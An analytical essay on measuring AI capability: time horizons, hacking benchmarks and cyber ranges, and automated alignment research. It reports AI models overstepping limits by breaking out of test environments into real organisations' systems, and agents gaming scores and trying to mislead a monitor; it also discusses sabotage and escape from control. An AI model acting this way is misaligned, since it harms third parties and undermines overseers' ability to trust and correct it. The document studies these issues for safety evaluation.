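AI systems are weaker at work that calls for judgement, probably because of how they are trained. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, much of the progress in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Nearly all of METR's older tasks had automatic checks, so they came from the kind of work that this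 training improves most.

The pseudonymous author shash42 makes a stronger accusation in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), arguing that steady doubling follows almost automatically because developers are trying to improve on the kinds of tasks METR uses and METR assumes an S-shaped curve. The claim about the curve is wrong because many other curves produce the same exponential trend, as a reply to *How to game the METR plot* points out. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR's method estimates models' horizons without using their release dates, so it doesn't force the horizons to rise steadily over time.

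The part about training is harder to dismiss, because a developer can train for METR's tasks without using them. It can make thousands of similar ones, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research engineering ones, but neither rules out training on similar tasks. A model trained this way does get better at such tasks, so its higher horizon is real, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would do other work that takes people equally long.

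### Measuring horizons at work

If messiness matters this much, AI systems should have much shorter horizons in real jobs than on benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how their own researchers use AI, and Naam, a technology writer, compared these data with METR's chart. METR had no reliable measurements for the newest models, so Naam estimated their 80% horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

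Naam also reports a larger gap, using an estimate that the best models available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the workplace horizon for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

At first sight, the twelve-minute figure seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claims about its systems. In September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), was more reserved and described where the agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports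 that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks of two to four hours.

All three statements can be true together. An S-shaped curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at just under three hours has a slope of about 0.4, which is fairly shallow. It crosses 50% at a little over two hours and predicts that the agents would complete about one in five tasks that take a researcher three working days. An "intern" with this record would complete some three-day tasks but fail a fifth of 12-minute ones, which would be unusual for a human employee. Naam's figure for OpenAI is therefore at least consistent with the company's own numbers.

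Length explains only part of the unevenness. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the work of running finished models. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, length alone would explain a gap that large if the programming tasks were about 16 times as long as the checks. Some of the gap may well come from length, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than complex programming. But someone deciding whether to give an agent a task at OpenAI would want to know what kind of task it is before asking how long it takes.

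Google's evidence suggests the same. In its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google concluded that AI was not significantly speeding up its AI research from end to end, although it was automating some components with people still involved. This would be surprising if Google's systems could reliably do a day's research by themselves. The finding is consistent with a short workplace horizon, but it fits an hour as well as nine minutes.

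Naam's critics have raised three main objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right way to estimate a time horizon. Using it does assume a stable relationship between its points and METR's hours. Extrapolating METR's own data isn't safe either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) shows that four reasonable models fit the data about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Still, Naam's estimate is not wildly high. If the smaller ratios are based on the same workplace figures, OpenAI's model would have an 80% benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours. A system with a 50% horizon of a working week and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

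Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that the best models on the benchmarks are not the ones in the workplace data. This could explain why the ratios of 133 and 177 are so large, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, for which Naam matched the models.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious, because real requests may lack necessary information or ask for something that can't be done, while METR tries to remove such tasks. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes on possible tasks. If 15% of the requests it gets at work are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop to about 10 minutes, even though its ability hadn't changed. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

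The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling only from 4 hours to about 2 hours and 40 minutes in the same example, so it is a better basis for the comparison. The gap is still almost twentyfold. OpenAI's agents reach 50% at a little over two hours, against about 40 hours for the strongest systems on METR's new tasks. Part of this gap may come from differences in whose time is measured, rather than from the AI systems. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI describes its tasks by how long a skilled researcher would need, and people who already know the project may be several times faster. If they were three times as fast and 15% of requests were impossible, messiness and other factors would still have to account for a ratio of about four.

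These are guesses, but somebody could replace them with measurements by timing newcomers and insiders on a sample of real requests and having experts identify the impossible ones. For now, Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do unaided at work, but 33 and 41 are poor estimates of how much. The claim that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict may matter more, because differences in how people time tasks would affect the level of a horizon but shouldn't slow its growth. Still, four months of data on an 80% horizon is very little to go on.

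### What human time is good for

Human time is useful for comparing AI systems on the same kind of work. If one system has a 2-hour horizon on METR's tasks and another has a 10-hour horizon, the second will almost certainly do better on new programming tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests, even if the hours are off by a factor of two. The horizons alone don't show that the second system can do five times as much of a programmer's job, or that it is better at something unrelated to software.

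An inability argument needs more care, because short horizons on workplace tasks don't by themselves show that AI systems are too unreliable to be dangerous. An 80% success rate is a standard for employers, but a criminal may be content with 20%. On the curve for OpenAI's agents, the horizon is 12 minutes at 80% and three working days at 20%. The discount for messy work may not apply to crime either, because much office work is hard to score, while someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell at once whether it worked.

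## How difficult are the cyberattacks that AI systems can carry out?

The strongest AI systems can, without human help, break into a simulated company network that experts spent five months designing and securing. That network had no staff on duty to remove intruders, so a real company with a good security team could be considerably harder to break into. Still, a high difficulty score is probably a more direct sign of danger in hacking than in any other field, because many of the test tasks would be crimes if someone did them to a stranger's computer.

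### Contest puzzles and the fastest team

Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag challenges from security contests. The player has to find a weakness in a program or website and use it to reach a secret piece of text, the flag. A challenge's first-solve time is how long the fastest team in the contest took to solve it. This is a convenient measure of difficulty because the organisers already record it and the contestants are skilled and trying to finish quickly.

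*Cybench* (2024) collects 40 challenges from four contests, ranging from toy puzzles to realistic simulations of professional hacking. The fastest team took 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve the hardest one. In 2024, agents built on leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, working without hints, solved only challenges that the fastest team had solved in 11 minutes or less. By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*

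Scores on Cybench are hard to compare because testers count attempts differently. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Even by that count, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7 of the 40 challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) averages three runs on 39 of the challenges. A system with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt at every challenge would score about 20% when runs are averaged and 89% when one success in ten attempts is enough.

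First-solve time also depends on the number of teams, because the fastest team is likely to be faster when more compete. The same challenge would therefore look easier in a big contest than in a small one. The clock may also keep running while a team sleeps or works on something else, so a challenge with a first-solve time of 25 hours might take much less than 25 hours of work.

### How long a hacking task can be

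The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own collection of 96 short tasks covering skills such as cryptography and finding weaknesses in websites. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them into four levels by the experience they typically require. The lowest level is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks need about one to three years of experience in security, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. The levels reflect how rare a skill is rather than how long the work takes, so an expert could finish an expert task quickly.

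AISI also calculates time horizons, for which it estimates how long each task would take a security expert. It has timed people on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This isn't comparable to METR's 50% horizons because the success rate, tasks and computing budget all differ.

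In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

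It is unclear how far above, because the test had no tasks hard enough to measure this. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens.

AISI keeps that limit because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, since every model works under the same conditions. But it is the opposite of good elicitation, so these horizons are a poor basis for an inability argument.

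Lyptus Research has made independent estimates with METR's method. According to Epoch AI, its tests include very simple tasks, such as turning an English instruction into a computer command, which help to place weak models on the scale. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of this kind of work, puts the open-weight model GLM-5 5.7 months behind the best closed models. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.)

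Hacking ability seems to grow about as fast as general software ability. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons for software doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in reasoning, programming and working alone. If so, a model can get better at hacking without anyone intending it, and a long software horizon is a reason to test for hacking ability.

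### From puzzles to whole networks

An attack on a company usually takes many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders.

A range measures reliability as well as skill. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attack. A system that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish 72% of the time. If the first system learned to notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, it would finish 92% of the time. A system could therefore go from usually failing to nearly always succeeding without becoming able to do harder steps.

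In practice the steps aren't equally hard. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked a skill needed for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters because a person helping the model could probably supply a plan more easily than a rare skill.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
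|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten runs each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck, unlike the difference on Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as AISI's hardest range so far, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. The typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the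 fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several caveats to this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to alarms. One of the usual Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models skip part of the intended work. They may therefore have solved an easier problem than the one AISI designed, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same network.

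Shorter tests had given little warning of this jump. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on a group of short network attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Despite these similar scores, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Descriptions of Zero Energy also call it hardened, so that word, like "difficult", means little without details of which protections were in place.

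### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Hackers need to find a weakness and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI examined these two abilities separately after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, so the April model scored about what the trend predicted for November. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

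Some people had thought the two models were equally good. Epoch attributes this partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws rose to about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models for this kind of work, so people were also searching much harder for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

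According to the maintainers of curl, a widely used and very heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found most of the flaws that could be found. It could also mean that curl has few flaws left, or that the remaining ones are too hard for any current model to find. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so nobody can calculate what share a system finds. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

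### How soon anyone can have the same abilities

A company can monitor the users of its closed model and block some requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models therefore gives a rough idea of how much time defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3. In AISI's comparison, the gap was larger on cyber ranges, the harder test. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on the ranges. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average,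 compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the leading models, one could match the Zero Energy results by about the middle of 2027. This is an extrapolation, and Zero Energy may be a harder step for open-weight models than the tests behind the estimate. Still, any argument that open-weight models are unable to carry out such attacks should have an expiry date. Open-weight models can also be useful to criminals without reaching the top of the scale. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

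### What a real attack adds

In a capture-the-flag contest, players know that the system has a weakness they can exploit, and finding the flag confirms that they have succeeded. A real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable weakness, or break in and find nothing worth stealing. Contest scores therefore probably overstate how well an AI system would do in real attacks, at least against a particular target. Criminals who don't care whom they rob can move on to an easier victim.

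Defenders make every step of an attack riskier. If each of 32 steps has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of raising none is only 19%. AISI's older ranges don't penalize agents for raising alarms. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra's scores on attacking networks and exploiting flaws reached 100%. This is some evidence that a system can become much better at breaking in without becoming better at staying hidden, a difference that a single difficulty score for hacking would not show.

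Other attacks depend on one rare success instead of many ordinary ones. If a system solved a network like Zero Energy in only one run out of fifty, fifty runs at $168 each would cost $8,400, which a criminal gang could easily afford. But paying for more runs won't always help, because repeated runs often have the same outcome.

### When the tests reached real systems

In summer 2026, AI developers and AISI disclosed that models had broken out of their tests or acted against real people and organisations. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three intrusions into the systems of three organisations.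 It later found a fourth, from January, in runs that the first search had missed.

The four Anthropic cases had the same cause. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The wrong instructions make the conduct easier to understand, but a careful professional who saw signs of a real company's data would stop and ask.

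AISI's own incident involved no such misconfiguration, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That is 21%, compared with a tiny fraction of the 141,000. Neither figure is a general rate of misconduct, because the tasks and the opportunities to reach real systems differed.

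These incidents required hacking ability, but a difficulty score could not have shown which runs would do harm, because breaking into a real machine, which harms somebody, takes the same skill as breaking into a simulated one. The outcome depended on whether the system recognised that the machine was real and whether it then stopped. A capture-the-flag challenge tests neither, since it is scored only on whether the system obtains the flag.

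The incidents have also made it harder to measure hacking ability. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting that access makes the tests safer, but they may now underestimate what a model could do in a real attack.

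## Can AI systems do the hard parts of AI research and alignment research?

AI systems can now do some parts of AI research better than human experts. They can also find training methods that reduce known alignment failures, such as lying under pressure, in other models. They are much weaker at designing good tests and judging arguments. Their work could bring dangerous systems sooner by speeding up AI research, but it could also speed up alignment research, which could help make those systems safe.

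### Would useful research come before dangerous abilities?

One hopeful argument is that AI systems may be able to do useful alignment research before they are able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the research requires an ability of 5 on some scale, and the easiest task that could lead to a catastrophe requires 7. A system with an ability of 6 could then do the research but couldn't cause the catastrophe, even if it were badly aligned. People could run thousands of copies of it and use the results to align stronger systems. Jan Leike has called a system that does this job a minimal viable product for alignment.

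This is an inability argument, so it doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment already. It does require alignment research to take less ability than causing a catastrophe, which may not be the case. Someone who designs safeguards against a deceptive AI has to work out how it would get around them. The research also takes programming, long-term planning and a good understanding of how AI systems work, which would all help a system trying to escape human control. If alignment research and the catastrophe both require an ability of 7, no system could do the research while still too weak to cause the catastrophe. Yudkowsky is sceptical of the plan for similar reasons.

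The evidence on hacking partly supports the sceptics. AI systems' hacking ability has grown about as fast as their general software ability, and the strongest systems can already break into a simulated company network by themselves. If that counts as a dangerous task, AI systems have gained a dangerous ability before they can do all of alignment research. But breaking into one company is far easier than overpowering humanity, so AI systems could still become able to do alignment research before they can cause the worst catastrophes.

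The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar gap in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. If good monitoring raises the ability needed to cause a catastrophe from 7 to 8, systems between 7 and 8 also become safe to use for research. The size of the gap therefore depends on people's precautions as well as on how hard the tasks are.

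### Stronger systems are harder to align

Alignment research also varies in difficulty. Stopping a weak chatbot from flattering its users is presumably much easier than aligning a system more intelligent than its makers. One can plot the difficulty of the necessary research against the capability of the system to be aligned. The line slopes upward, and its steepness matters a great deal.

Suppose that a system of capability c can do research up to difficulty c, and that the difficulty of aligning such a system is c²/10. A system of capability 4 could then align one of capability 6.3, because 6.3²/10 is about 4. That system could align one of capability 7.9, which could align one of 8.9. The gains shrink, and capability never passes 10, where aligning a system is as difficult as the hardest research it can do. If the difficulty were only c/2, each system could align one twice as capable, and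 there would be no such limit.

Nobody has measured the real line. Success with today's systems shows where part of it lies but not how steeply it rises later, so people can agree on the current evidence and still disagree about whether the plan will work. Even a process that stalls might be enough if the systems it produces can help people in other ways, such as by making it easier to monitor AI or agree on a pause.

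The example also assumes that each system does its research honestly and that people recognise good results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers how the plan could fail even if AI systems are capable enough. People might not be able to tell good research from bad, a misaligned system might sabotage its work, or developers might not give the research enough time and computing power.

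Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical research than conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. An experiment can show whether a new training method makes a model lie less often, but experts may disagree about a conceptual argument for years. He suggests that automated empirical research could help make it safer to automate conceptual research.

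This seems sensible, but empirical research depends on conceptual work from the start because someone has to decide what to measure. If researchers choose the wrong measure of honesty, many careful experiments could make them more confident without making them any safer.

### Choosing good experiments

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents with human experts on AI research, using seven open-ended engineering tasks. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, they scored twice as high. But the benchmark tested programming and the choice of experiments together, so its scores didn't show which of the two limited the agents.

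*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) separates these skills. It defines "research taste" as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark provides the problems and tests experiment design and interpretation. The system being tested describes each experiment in words, and a programming agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports the results. Human experts used the same agent, and nobody told it whether it was working for a person or a model.

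The benchmark has eight tasks, which the researchers keep secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. The tasks include choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts, so some of the work is alignment research. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful GPU. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts tried each task, and the researchers used the best attempt as the standard.

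Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing a system needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 GPU-hours and a system needs 20, the system's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models they tested, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. However, the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who had an AI assistant.

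A multiplier of 2.3 also doesn't mean that the system's results were 2.3 times as good. The computing multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A system that is only slightly ahead might reach the expert's final score in 20 hours and get a multiplier of 2. That saving matters to someone with very little computing power, but the final scores are more useful to someone who wants a much better result.

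The models also used some poor experimental methods. The strongest experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed one of the methods. The lack of new components therefore doesn't show that AI systems can't do the most creative part of research. Forty hours on a single GPU may be too little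 for inventing something to be worthwhile.

### Automated researchers and known alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI systems directly on alignment research. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, seeking power and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small open-weight model to behave better. The work went like this:

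1. Other agents surveyed the existing research on the failure.
2. Each of the five agents proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it, before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
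5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would close half of the gap. The researchers then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which favors methods that help on all of them. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another would score 10%, compared with 26% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

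An agent could improve these scores without making the model safer in general, so the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also improved on the untrained model's score on the hidden one. Methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models usually did better in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in difficult situations and looks for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests. Having several benchmarks helped, because methods developed on only one didn't generalise.

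The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to develop a method, which the researchers then implemented. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. The result shows that agents can search through a large number of methods for about $4 an hour in model costs, but not that they have better ideas than people who can also run experiments.

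The agents mostly stayed close to known methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach from earlier research. Starting an agent with a human idea didn't improve its results. When the researchers accepted only proposals that another model rated as novel, the audit results were much better for power-seeking but worse for flattery.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

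This looks like one small step along the line in the two-dimensional picture. The models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and when Epoch launched the index, a two-point difference corresponded to a time horizon only about a third longer. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same kind of audit score that the researchers reported. The experiment shows that a model can reduce known failures in a slightly stronger one with few resources, but it provides very little evidence about a much stronger system that can recognise an audit and behave well only during it.

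The agents also sometimes tried to raise their scores by cheating. The researchers confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but a more determined agent might hide its cheating better.

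### How much a better model helps a researcher

These agents worked with little human help, whereas most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests how much a better assistant speeds people up. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster.

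The people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment strengthens this comparison because the better researchers couldn't all choose the better model. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. It also covers only one task, whose result can be measured in time.

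The effect on a whole research project would probably be smaller. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on work like this and the other half on decisions that the new model doesn't speed up. A speed-up of 1.8 on the first half would make the whole project only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. This is one reason to study an entire company as well, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

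### Designing tests and judging arguments

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks in November to test judgement, and these are closer to the decisions that might hold a project back. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. METR's wording is the better guide because it describes a clear improvement over the year, though it still suggests that the best models are only just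 good enough. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

This weakness matters for the automated alignment researchers because they depended on benchmarks that people had chosen and checked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to work towards if a failure were too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. They suggest that AI could help turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, but that is a form of evaluation design. If models get much better at designing evaluations, they could extend the same search to many more alignment problems.

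Anthropic has tried to measure models' judgement by comparing it with that of experienced AI safety researchers. Its benchmark, TASTE, has 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers prefer. Anthropic looked for cases where people agree, but still estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that disagrees with the benchmark may therefore have poor judgement, or the answer may be debatable.

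*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a collection of literature that ended in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions of research but were far behind human communities on concrete approaches. Using later research as the standard avoids relying on a few people's opinions, but it would penalise a brilliant proposal that nobody else pursued and reward a bad one that became fashionable. This is a serious limitation for alignment research, where the field itself may be pursuing the wrong ideas.

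### How easy success is to check

The tasks that AI systems do well have results that a program can measure within minutes or hours, such as how fast a script runs or how often a model lies on a benchmark. Designing a useful evaluation or judging a philosophical argument has no such measure. How quickly and clearly someone can check success may therefore be a second dimension of difficulty, alongside the time a task takes people.

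METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that where progress is easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A MirrorCode task that would take a person several weeks could therefore be easier for an AI system than a strategic decision that might take a person an hour.

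One way to include this in the formula for time horizons is to subtract a penalty, k, when success is hard to check:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(H / t) − k

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tasks with clear feedback, and β is 0.6. If k is 2.4 for some kind of judgement, the penalty has the same effect as doubling the task's length four times, because 2.4 / 0.6 = 4. Four doublings are a factor of 16, so the system's horizon for that work would be 40 / 16 = 2.5 hours. These values are illustrative, and a single penalty is too simple, but the formula shows how two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

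Clear checks could help because developers can use them to train a model by reinforcement learning, and because the model can use them during a task to tell whether its latest attempt was an improvement. The evidence for the first reason is that recent progress has been fastest where checking is easy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on that kind of set-up. A computer can score WeirdML too, so easy checking may matter mainly because it makes training possible, and developers still have to do the training. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

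Jaffe and Sherburn tested the second reason more directly by making harder versions of four TasteVal tasks, in which they hid how they would score the results. The models could still run experiments, but they had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. Their computing multipliers fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of feedback, because the underlying problems stayed the same.

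It is still weak evidence. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts also never tried the harder versions, so they might have slowed down just as much. The two models' drops were also proportionally similar, so they don't suggest that progress is slower when the score is hidden.

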